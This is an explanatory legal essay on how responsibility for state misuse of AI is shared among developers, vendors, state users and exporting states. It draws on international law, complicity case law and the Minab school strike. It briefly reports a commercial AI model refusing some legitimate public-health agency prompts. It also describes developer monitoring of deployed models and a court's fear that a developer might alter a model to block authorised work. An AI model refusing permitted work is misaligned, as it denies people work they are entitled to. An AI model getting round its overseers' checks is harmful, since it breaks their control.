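# Who Is Legally Responsible When a State Misuses AI: Developers, Vendors, State Users and Exporting States

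## The AI supply chain and the kinds of legal responsibility

Governments buy much of their artificial intelligence from companies. When a government uses an AI system to persecute, spy on or unlawfully kill people, more than one party may be legally responsible, under more than one body of law. International law deals with the state that did the harm, and criminal law deals with individuals. Victims can sue for damages, and regulators can impose fines. Most of these rules predate general-purpose AI models, and lawyers disagree about how far the rules extend.

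The developer is the company that trains the model. The vendor builds the model into a product or service and sells it to the user, and sometimes the developer and vendor are the same company. The state user is the army, police force or intelligence service that operates the system. The exporting state is the country where the developer or vendor is based, and its government can license, restrict or forbid the supply.

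The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. Developer D, a company in state C, licenses a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, to vendor V in state B. D did not build the model for any harmful use. V uses it to build a tool that ranks dissidents, and the police of state A use the tool to detain and torture them. Because D and V are based in different countries, there are two exporting states, C and B. The example leaves open what D and V knew about the police of A, and how the model got from D to V and then to A. Legal responsibility depends heavily on both.

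### What each party knows and controls

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain from a regulator's perspective. A developer trains the model, one or more intermediaries adapt it to a particular use, and a user gets output from it. The effects fall on a "recipient" who had no part in producing them. In the example, the recipient is the detainee.

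Knowledge and control are spread unevenly along this chain. D knows its model's limits and known failures but does not know what people will do with it. V is probably smaller and less technically able than D, yet V is the one who shaped the model for the setting where the harm happened. The police know best what they want the tool for, and may know little about its faults. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the chain has a complete picture. They would divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the user still the primary one to answer. (Microsoft, which is itself a large supplier of AI, funds the project behind the paper.)

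Their argument needs some care here, because Reed and colleagues are mostly thinking of banks and online platforms whose AI does something nobody wanted. They see no regulatory difficulty where the AI does what its user wanted and expected, as it did in the example. The police wanted a list of dissidents and got one, so they cannot plead ignorance. The relevant ignorance is further up the chain. V can hardly have misunderstood a tool for ranking dissidents, but D may know only that it has a paying customer, a software company in state B.

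*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, to describe how companies see little of the chain beyond the partners they have contracts with. D therefore sees little beyond V. The governments of B and C see even less unless their export rules oblige a company to apply for a licence and name the buyer. But their diplomats and intelligence services may know very well how the police of A treat dissidents. So the party that knows most about the buyer may know nothing about the software, and vice versa.

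### Three ways a model reaches a state

How much D can see and stop depends heavily on the form of delivery.

In the first form, the developer hosts the model on servers it controls, and the customer sends requests over a network. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, rates the developer's level of control as high because it can add technical limits to the legal ones in its contract. OpenAI described such an arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which covers its supply of models to the US defence department for classified work. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", meaning the filters and monitors around the model, and can update the classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. Its own security-cleared staff stay involved, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.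 The contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", with some named limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI believes it can check that nobody crosses those limits, but outsiders can't confirm this because the work is classified.

A developer that hosts its model can cut off a bad customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. But a host does not always know who is behind the requests it receives. If V sits between D and the police, D may see thousands of requests to sort and score names without learning that the names belong to dissidents in state A.

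In the second form the model goes onto the customer's own systems, which in national security work often means classified ones. The best evidence on this comes from litigation between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Along the way the court set out what a developer can do with a model once the department has it:

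- Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model.
- A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.
- The model does not change over time. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The court therefore called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit". The finding is solid because the government did not rebut this evidence and had backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access. On the ordinary commercial version of Claude, by contrast, Anthropic can detect some harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners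 fixed the problem.

A second court was more concerned about the developer's power. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the government, in a separate case under a different statute. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

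The two rulings conflict on the law, but their descriptions of the technology are more compatible than that suggests. A developer has no control over a copy it has already handed over, but it still decides how to train the next one and whether to hand it over. In the invented example, D can therefore plead "we had no control" only about the version already running in the police station, not about the whole relationship.

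The third form is the release of downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run it. Brown points out that people may download such a model and use it without telling its developer. Open-source licences commonly let them modify it too. D then has no customer list, cannot cut anyone off, and might never learn that V exists. The government of C has no individual sale to license. Many real deals fall between the second and third forms. Brown describes companies that sell a complete model, with direct access to it, to a single buyer who then trains it further on its own data. This leaves the seller with less knowledge and control than a host.

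### Four kinds of responsibility

**State responsibility** is a state's responsibility under international law. The standard text is a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2002). The articles are not a treaty, and the Assembly only "takes note" of them, but international courts treat many of them as statements of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrong when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is attributed to it, meaning that the law counts the conduct as the state's own. Attribution is easy to establish for a police force. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state, and Article 7 extends this to officers who exceed their authority or ignore instructions.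 Under Article 3, state A cannot defend itself by showing that the torture was legal at home.

The responsible state must stop the wrong and make full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or apologising. The articles let other states demand this. Even when a government tortures its own citizens, Article 48 lets any state complain, because the breached obligation is owed to the international community as a whole. Victims need another route, such as a regional human rights court with jurisdiction over A.

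Companies fall outside this scheme. The Commission's commentary, in the copy published by the African human rights institute IHRDA, explains that the articles do not cover the responsibility of "other non-State entities". If V's staff had worked under the direction or control of the police, Article 8 would make their conduct an act of state A, and A would be responsible for it. States B and C can be responsible for their own conduct, most obviously under the rule on states that knowingly aid another state's wrong.

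**Individual criminal responsibility** applies to people. A prosecutor could charge the officers who carried out the torture, the commanders who ordered it and, if the law on accomplices reaches that far, an executive or engineer at V or D. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, allows the court to try only "natural persons", meaning human beings. The University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility* contains the full text. AJAR's *Individual criminal responsibility*, a training text from an Asian human rights group, explains that the court therefore has no jurisdiction over states or organisations, so it could try V's chief executive but not V itself. Some national systems, including France's, do prosecute companies.

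The facts in the example would also not be enough for the ICC, which in peacetime can treat torture as a crime against humanity only if it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Without such an attack, the case belongs to national courts. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, convicting an individual does not relieve the state of responsibility. Article 58 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) preserves the individual responsibility of anyone acting on a state's behalf.

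**Civil liability** is liability to pay the victims. A survivor sues in a national court, and the possible defendants are D, V, individual officers and executives, and in principle state A. State immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally may not judge another country, will usually keep A out of foreign courts, which makes the companies more attractive targets. Depending on the country, a survivor might allege that the company was careless or was an accomplice, or might rely on the rules for defective products. The EU has recently widened its defective-product rules. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also fits state misuse poorly, because a tool that ranks dissidents accurately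 is not defective in the ordinary sense.

**Regulatory penalties** are fines and orders that a public authority imposes for breaking a rule, whether or not any victim sues. The money usually goes to the state. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed example, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes its two main definitions. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its authority. Both definitions include public authorities, so a police force in the EU can have its own duties, though each member state decides how far its authorities can be fined. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties for the new system. V is roughly in this position.

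The Act has large gaps, though. It excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Because it covers systems sold or used in the EU, a tool that V builds in Europe purely for police elsewhere can fall outside it. State A's regulators are also unlikely to fine state A's police quickly. Penalties are more likely to come from authorities where the companies are based. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case concerns cyberattacks that the state says involved OpenAI's models, not misuse by a government, but it is a current example of a public authority suing a developer directly.

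### Two meanings of due diligence

The phrase "due diligence" appears on both sides of this subject and means different things.

For a state, it means taking reasonable care to prevent harm that comes from its territory. Falling short is a breach of international law and falls under the first kind of responsibility above. The UN articles cover what follows once a state has broken some other rule, so they do not create this duty. Anyone who wants to hold state C to a standard of care over D's exports must first find the duty in a treaty or in custom. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event happens.

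Due diligence is a company's process for finding, preventing and remedying harm linked to its business. It comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the Principles, as Brown quotes them, companies should "avoid infringing on the human rights of others" and deal with harms they are involved in. The Principles do not legally bind companies, but some countries have since written parts of them into statutes, and a company that fails to comply with those statutes can face a civil claim or a penalty.

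Either D or C can fail without the other failing. D might vet V thoroughly and keep good records while the government of C does nothing, despite having intelligence reports about the police of A. Or C might run a strict licensing system and D might lie on the licence form.

### The five positions

Lawyers and campaigners divide over which of these parties should carry the weight. Applied to the example, their views come down to five:

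1. State A should answer, because its police chose to torture people and did it.
2. V, and D too if it knew enough, should answer as accomplices, because a supplier who knowingly helps with a crime shares the blame for it.
3. D and V should answer for failing to look, because companies owe a duty of due diligence even when they did not know what the police were doing.
4. States B and C should answer, because they could have stopped the supply and let it go ahead.
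5. D, if it is a frontier developer (one that trains the most capable general-purpose models), should pay for serious harm its model causes without anyone having to prove it was at fault, a rule called strict liability.

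## The case that the state using the system should answer

In the invented example, the police of state A chose whom to detain, gave the orders and carried out the torture. This broke the international ban on torture, which binds governments and allows no exceptions. Developer D and vendor V may have sped up the work, but neither had the power to arrest anybody. The case for holding the state user responsible rests on these facts and needs no new law.

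The same reasoning applies in war. The armed forces, not the software company, give the order to fire, and they must tell civilians from soldiers, check a target before firing and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

### From a broken rule to an act of the state

Under the UN articles on state responsibility, a claimant has to show a breach and attribution.

To establish a breach, the claimant identifies a treaty or customary rule that binds the state and shows that the state's conduct fell short of it. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, explains that this is easier than proving a crime because the claimant need not show damage or, as a rule, that anyone intended the harm or was at fault. A few rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, do have a mental element. A state that causes severe damage without breaking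 any rule is not responsible under the articles.

Attribution under Article 4 is as simple for an army as for the police of state A. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* applies Article 4 directly to armies that fight with AI.

Article 5 covers private bodies that a state's law empowers to use governmental authority. The Commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms working as prison guards. If a statute in state A let V decide who goes on a detention list, V's decisions would be acts of state A.

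Article 8, which covers people whom a state directs or controls, is harder to apply because courts disagree about how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, requires "effective control" over the specific operation. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", meaning a role in organising or planning. Zigane prefers the looser test for AI because opaque software makes it very hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But the ICJ kept its stricter test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. V's engineers would not meet either test if they only sold and serviced the tool.

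None of these articles has an exception for faulty equipment. If an army shells the wrong village because its software misread an image, the army still fired the shells. Boutin also cites the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the court held that the law of war covers future weapons as well as past ones.

A machine's error can still affect whether the state breached its obligations. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and a commander who makes a reasonable mistake after proper checks has not broken that rule. A government could therefore argue that it reasonably relied on a system that normally works.

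Boutin answers that the state's duties start long before the attack. A state must make sure that a system can comply with the law before adopting it, which includes testing any system it buys. If the system can't comply, the state must stop developing it or restore more human involvement. "Wilful blindness is not an excuse", Boutin writes, and neither is a supplier's secrecy. This leaves the reliance defence rather narrow, since it would protect only a government that tested the system, knew its error rate and checked its output. The defence does not arise in the police example, because no reasonable mistake makes torture lawful.

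### Whether autonomous systems leave a gap

Some writers argue that highly autonomous systems leave a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible. Applied to states, the argument is that a state can act only through people. If a weapon selects and attacks targets faster than its operator can follow, the operator's supervision makes no difference to the outcome, so there is arguably no human conduct for the law to attribute to the state.

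Several lawyers, according to Boutin, find this easy to answer: whatever the armed forces do in their official capacity is the state's act, with or without AI. Boutin thinks they skip a step, because the articles do presuppose human conduct. The solution is to look for it earlier, among the people who bought the system, set its limits and sent it into use. Boutin works through four situations:

- An operator uses image recognition as an aid while also seeing the scene directly. The operator's own acts count.
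- An air defence system fires by itself once someone has switched it on. The operator has little time to abort and little idea of what is happening, so what counts is the decision to deploy the system and the limits set on it.
- Software suggests targets and an officer approves or rejects them. If the officer's control is real, the officer's decision counts. If it is a formality, the conduct to look at is that of the officials who adopted the system.
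- A future system behaves as an independent agent beyond anyone's control. A court could treat the machine itself as acting for the state under Article 8, but Boutin dislikes this route because it implies that software has a kind of legal personality.

Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. That conclusion is convincing for any system now in use, and omissions, such as failing to supervise a machine, count as conduct. But instead of proving one officer's decision, a claimant has to build the case from test results, purchasing files and internal warnings, which militaries tend to keep secret.

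The gap is more serious for individuals. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who approved a list that looked sound did not intend to kill civilians. State responsibility is useful partly because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty person.

Even if a government tests a system thoroughly and uses it carefully, the system might still kill civilians. If nobody broke a rule, the state owes no reparation under the articles. Boutin raises the possibility of strict liability for states that use military AI, which would cover this case, but says it would require new rules.

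### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. All the reported death counts exceed 150, and most of the dead were children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 26 November 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian officials gave 168 dead, around 110 of them children, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175 dead. Egypt Independent, citing Iranian state media, gives 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. The figure 168 appears as both the total and the number of children, so someone has probably confused the two.

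The evidence that the missile was American is about as strong as it can be without an official admission. A US military inquiry reached that preliminary finding in March, according to two US officials cited by The Intercept. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school on the day the school was hit. As of July, the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame, according to an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

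The reason for the strike is less certain. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The US target database was apparently older than the wall. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran, that the building was an approved target listed as a factory.

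According to two CNN sources cited by Common Dreams, senior commanders also ignored warnings about old target data out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information before the war began. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. This evidence comes largely from anonymous officials, and Common Dreams and The New Arab were retelling the same CNN report, so they are not independent sources.

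The role of AI is even less clear. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests targets, weapons and the units best placed to strike. Anthropic's Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by category and rank them by importance.

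It is unknown whether any of this contributed to the strike on the school. Klare calls AI's role "unclear", though he also describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the early speculation about AI wrong. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a person could have failed to update a record years ago, and software could then have added that record to a strike plan before anybody checked it. That is a guess until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

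The United States has had plenty of time to publish its findings on the Iran school strike. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, in April, according to Egypt Independent. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee passed a defence bill that would limit Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation. Members of Congress demanded its release again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures by September, partly by using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

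The legal analysis depends on little of the missing information. If the missile was American, Article 4 attributes the strike to the United States, whether a clerk, a commander or Maven chose the building. President Trump has said that the strike was not "on purpose". Lack of intent would matter in a war crimes trial, but it does not excuse the state.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reaches the same conclusion "whether the Pentagon used artificial intelligence or not". The best defence would be that commanders made a reasonable mistake on the opening day of a war. But the school had its own website and was active on social media, and the wall had stood for about ten years. If commanders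 also ignored warnings, the defence would be very hard to sustain. The evidence that they did comes from anonymous sources, so a breach is very likely but not yet proven.

ProPublica reports that the year before, the Trump administration had sidelined a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian deaths. No supplier could have made that decision, which strengthens the case for holding the state using the system responsible.

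Iran could claim reparation as the injured state. A precedent is its case over Iran Air Flight 655, which the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the ICJ in 1989, and in 1996 the United States settled and paid the victims' families $61.8 million. Iran brought that case partly under a 1955 treaty that the United States has since ended, so a similar claim over Minab would be harder to bring.

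### What the suppliers say

Suppliers accept the argument that the state using the system should answer for its misuse, and add that if the state makes the decisions, the company does not. They offer three supporting arguments of unequal strength.

One argument is that a tool has many uses. In BBC Science Focus' *'Our product is used, on occassion, to kill people'*, Nicolas Prettejohn, Palantir's UK head of AI, compared the company's software to Microsoft Excel. He was explaining that each client gets a separate copy, but the comparison also fits this argument, since nobody blames a spreadsheet company for how an army uses its software. The argument is strong for a general-purpose model like Claude but much weaker for Maven, which the Pentagon uses to find and strike targets.

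The suppliers rely most on the argument that a human makes the final decision. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that "there's always a human in the loop" and called Maven a "support tool". Asked about commanders under time pressure who might have officers rubber-stamp its output, he replied, "That's really a question for our military customers." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same argument about the Minab strike. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He still said it did not cross Anthropic's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude."

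Amodei's ignorance is believable, since a federal court found in August that Anthropic cannot see the prompts the department types into Claude. But it weakens the second statement, because someone who doesn't know what the software contributed can't know how much was left for the human to decide. In principle, human analysts are responsible for validating the AI's labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half, though individual officers may have had longer because many teams work at once and planners prepare lists in advance. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the pace leaves "very little time for meaningful verification". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* similarly warns that technology may end up driving human decisions.

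Palantir's own messages are also hard to reconcile. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, telling Bloomberg that people would remember Iran as the first large operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive with technology, with AI". But "driven" is sales language, and software can speed up a campaign without choosing what to bomb.

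The suppliers have a point that their customers set the requirements. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". That is mostly the customer's failure, but it does not stop a company that knows the danger from offering such features unasked.

Third, if victims can sue a supplier over what a government did, a judge ends up ruling on that government's conduct and on the foreign policy behind the sale. American courts have accepted versions of this argument. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), families whose relatives were killed or injured when the Israeli army demolished homes sued the maker of the bulldozers it used. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the US government had paid for the bulldozers, so a ruling would have meant judging its decision to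 help Israel. After the *Vincennes* disaster, passengers' families sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's computerised air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the same appeals court dismissed the claims against both, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force.

*Koohi* would be a serious obstacle for any family from Minab that sued Palantir or Anthropic in the United States. *Corrie* gives suppliers more limited protection, because the ruling depended on the US government having paid for the equipment. A company selling abroad commercially, without government money, could not rely on it in the same way.

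These points don't show that only the state using the system should answer. The UN articles do not deal with companies, so they don't settle whether suppliers are also responsible. A human's final decision makes the state responsible and may break the legal link between a supplier and the harm, but whether it does depends on what the supplier knew and on the rules for accomplices and negligence. Some suppliers say that responsibility lies with the military, but the Pentagon declined to comment when the BBC asked who would be responsible if systems like Maven went wrong.

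### The police of state A

The example is legally simpler than Minab. The officers are state organs, torture is a breach and intent is not in doubt. Even if the tool ranked the wrong person as a dissident, the error would not excuse State A, because torturing a real dissident is just as unlawful.

State A would also be responsible for a decision that no officer reviewed. Suppose it connects the tool to its border gates, so that anyone above a certain score is automatically stopped from leaving the country. The relevant human conduct is that of the officials who connected the tool and chose the threshold, so state A would answer for the travel ban as it does for the torture.

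D can argue that its model has thousands of uses. V would struggle to make that argument because it built a tool for ranking dissidents. Both can truthfully say that a police officer made the final decision. Neither can rely on *Corrie* unless the government of B or C paid for the tool.

The survivors may receive nothing from state A even if their case against it is watertight, because they will have difficulty getting anyone to enforce it. State immunity usually prevents them from suing in foreign courts, so state A would have to investigate its own police. Zigane lists ways in which other states can lawfully put pressure on state A, such as suspending exports of military AI or cutting off the digital infrastructure it runs on, but finds them reluctant because of alliances and the money in the arms trade.

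## The case that a supplier who knowingly helps is an accomplice

The police of state A committed the torture, but criminal law also punishes people who help. In most legal systems, a shopkeeper who sells poison knowing that the buyer means to murder someone with it is an accomplice to the murder. Lawyers who want to prosecute suppliers apply the same rule to companies. On their argument, if vendor V's executives knew what the police did to the people on V's lists and kept supplying the tool, they share the guilt, and so do developer D's executives if they knew too. The hard question is how much a supplier must know about the crime, or whether it must want the crime to happen.

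### What a prosecutor has to prove

The legal name for this kind of help is aiding and abetting. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reviews the case law, most of which comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

A prosecutor has to show that somebody committed the main crime and that the accused helped. Help can be practical, such as supplying equipment, or it can be encouragement, and a failure to act sometimes counts. The accused need not have agreed on anything with the people who committed the crime, and the help may come long before it and from another continent. Coco concludes that a developer can be an accomplice despite being far removed from the use of the system.

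The help must also have had a substantial effect on the crime. The tribunals never fixed a threshold for "substantial", but in its 2004 appeal judgment on the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, the ICTY held that prosecutors need not prove that the crime would not have happened without the help. So V cannot avoid liability by showing that the police could have drawn up the list by hand. It is less clear whether the ICC requires a substantial effect, though Coco finds the arguments for requiring one persuasive.

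For about a year, it seemed that aid also had to be "specifically directed" at crimes to make the supplier an accomplice. In February 2013 the ICTY's appeals judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, who had sent aid to Bosnian Serb forces. They reasoned that the aid did not meet this requirement because those forces were also fighting an ordinary war. Later that year the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the requirement when they upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for aiding rebels. A different ICTY appeals bench also rejected it in January 2014. If the requirement had survived, the supplier of anything with many lawful uses would have had a very strong defence.

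### Knowledge or purpose

The main disagreement is about the supplier's state of mind. Under customary international law, as the Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone courts read it, the helper must act deliberately and know that the act assists a crime, but need not want the crime to happen. The helper must be aware of the crime's "essential elements", in the Yugoslavia court's phrase, but need not know every detail. Knowing that the other person will probably commit one of several crimes is enough, if one of them then takes place.

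The ICC must follow the Rome Statute, and Article 25(3)(c) of the Statute covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, expressly including by supplying the means. Coco reads this as requiring that the helper intend to assist the crime, not just know that they are assisting it. But the helper need not share the perpetrator's intent. Someone who deliberately helps a genocide, knowing that the killers mean to destroy a people, can be guilty without wanting that people destroyed.

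The choice between a purpose test and a knowledge test matters a great deal to companies because they almost never want the crime, only the payment. Defenders of the purpose test argue that a knowledge test would endanger ordinary trade, since a firm that sells fuel or telephones to an army at war knows that some soldiers will commit crimes. Critics usually reply that the substantial-effect requirement already excludes most such sales, and that criminal law doesn't normally excuse people because their motive was money. The knowledge test has better support in customary law, but ICC judges are bound by their own statute, which refers to purpose.

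Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute provides a second route to liability, for contributing to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Because knowledge is enough, a supplier who only wants money can be guilty, even at the ICC. In 2014 the court used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped to get weapons to the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. Coco argues that a technology company that supplies or maintains an AI system while aware that the client means to use it for crime "may fall within the scope" of the provision.

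The purpose test still matters despite Article 25(3)(d), because that article requires the prosecutor to identify a group of people with a shared criminal purpose. A prosecutor could probably do that for a police unit that routinely tortures detainees, but not for a whole government in which some officials commit crimes.

### Poison gas and oil

Courts have tried suppliers since the end of the Second World War. The first important case involved Zyklon B, a pesticide with a lawful use. Tesch & Stabenow distributed it in Germany and sold it to the SS, which used some of it against lice and some to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried the firm's owner Bruno Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the technician Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution had to prove that the SS had killed Allied nationals with the gas, that the firm had supplied it, and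 that the accused knew it would be used to kill people.

The defendants said they knew only of the gas's use in pest control, but former employees testified about a travel report in which Tesch had discussed using it on people. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death, and the British hanged both. It acquitted Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had pointed out that there was no evidence Drosihn could have influenced or stopped the sales, so any knowledge he had would not have been enough to convict him.

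Two years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg ruled on directors of the chemical company IG Farben. The company part-owned Degesch, the firm that controlled the production and sale of Zyklon B, and several of the directors sat on Degesch's board. The tribunal acquitted them of taking part in the gassings because the evidence did not show that they knew about the killings. Large orders did not prove knowledge, since camps full of typhus needed a lot of pesticide. The parallel with AI is fairly close. V resembles the distributor who dealt with the SS, and D resembles the directors one step further up the supply chain.

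Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, is the clearest modern example of a convicted supplier. In the 1980s he sold Saddam Hussein's government hundreds of tonnes of thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical used in textile dyeing. Iraq turned it into mustard gas, which its forces used against Iranian troops and civilians and against Iraqi Kurds. Van Anraat said he thought the chemical was for textiles. The Dutch courts did not believe him, because he knew what it could be made into and kept selling it after Iraq's gas attacks were public knowledge.

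A court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court took off six months in 2009 because the proceedings had lasted too long. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. He knew that Iraq would use the gas, but prosecutors had not proved he knew that its leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier's knowledge has to match the crime charged, so a supplier can be guilty of one crime without being guilty of a worse one arising from the same attacks.

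Swedish judges are now deciding whether the rule covers a company that supplied nothing. Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter ran Lundin Oil, which explored for oil in southern Sudan during the civil war. According to the prosecutors, between 1999 and 2003 the company asked Sudan's government to put its army in charge of security around the oil sites, knowing that the army and its allied militias would have to take the area by force. The prosecutors say that bombing, shooting of civilians and burning of villages followed. Both men deny the charge of aiding a grave breach of international law.

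The case has run since 2014, and Andersen (2026), in *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet*, calls it the most extensive criminal trial in Swedish legal history. The court needs more time to write the judgment and now expects to deliver it on 17 February 2027 instead of 3 December 2026 (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). Per E. Samuelson, one of the defence lawyers, said that anything other than a complete acquittal would be unthinkable (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026).

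A conviction would extend the older cases considerably. Tesch and van Anraat supplied chemicals used to kill people, while Lundin and Schneiter are accused of asking a government for protection. An acquittal might have little bearing on AI, depending on whether the judges find that the request was never made, that it had no real effect on the attacks, or that the two men did not know what the army would do.

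### Surveillance and cement in the French courts

The closest precedent for V's tool is the French investigation of Amesys. In 2007 the company signed a contract to supply Libya's government with technology for intercepting communications and analysing the data. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, an entry in the Swiss group's database of international crimes cases, records the allegation that Muammar Gaddafi's regime used the technology to repress dissidents. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, and a judicial investigation followed in 2012.

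In June 2021 investigating judges charged four executives of Amesys and its successor, Nexa Technologies, according to *Surveillance & torture in Egypt & Libya* (2021) by FIDH, a federation of human rights groups and one of the complainants. The Libyan part of the case concerned complicity in torture. The Egyptian part, over sales to Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's government, concerned complicity in both torture and enforced disappearances. FIDH's background page, *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*, cites a 2017 report in the magazine *Télérama* that the company had changed its name and shareholders to sell to Egypt.

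Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit re Libya* reports that in November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives and cancelled those against two employees. The Libyan case was still at the stage of formal charges in April 2025, when TRIAL International last updated its entry. The current status of the Egyptian charges is uncertain. Fourteen years after the complaint, no court had decided whether selling the equipment was a crime. The suspects are presumed innocent, and the delay is a serious weakness in this approach.

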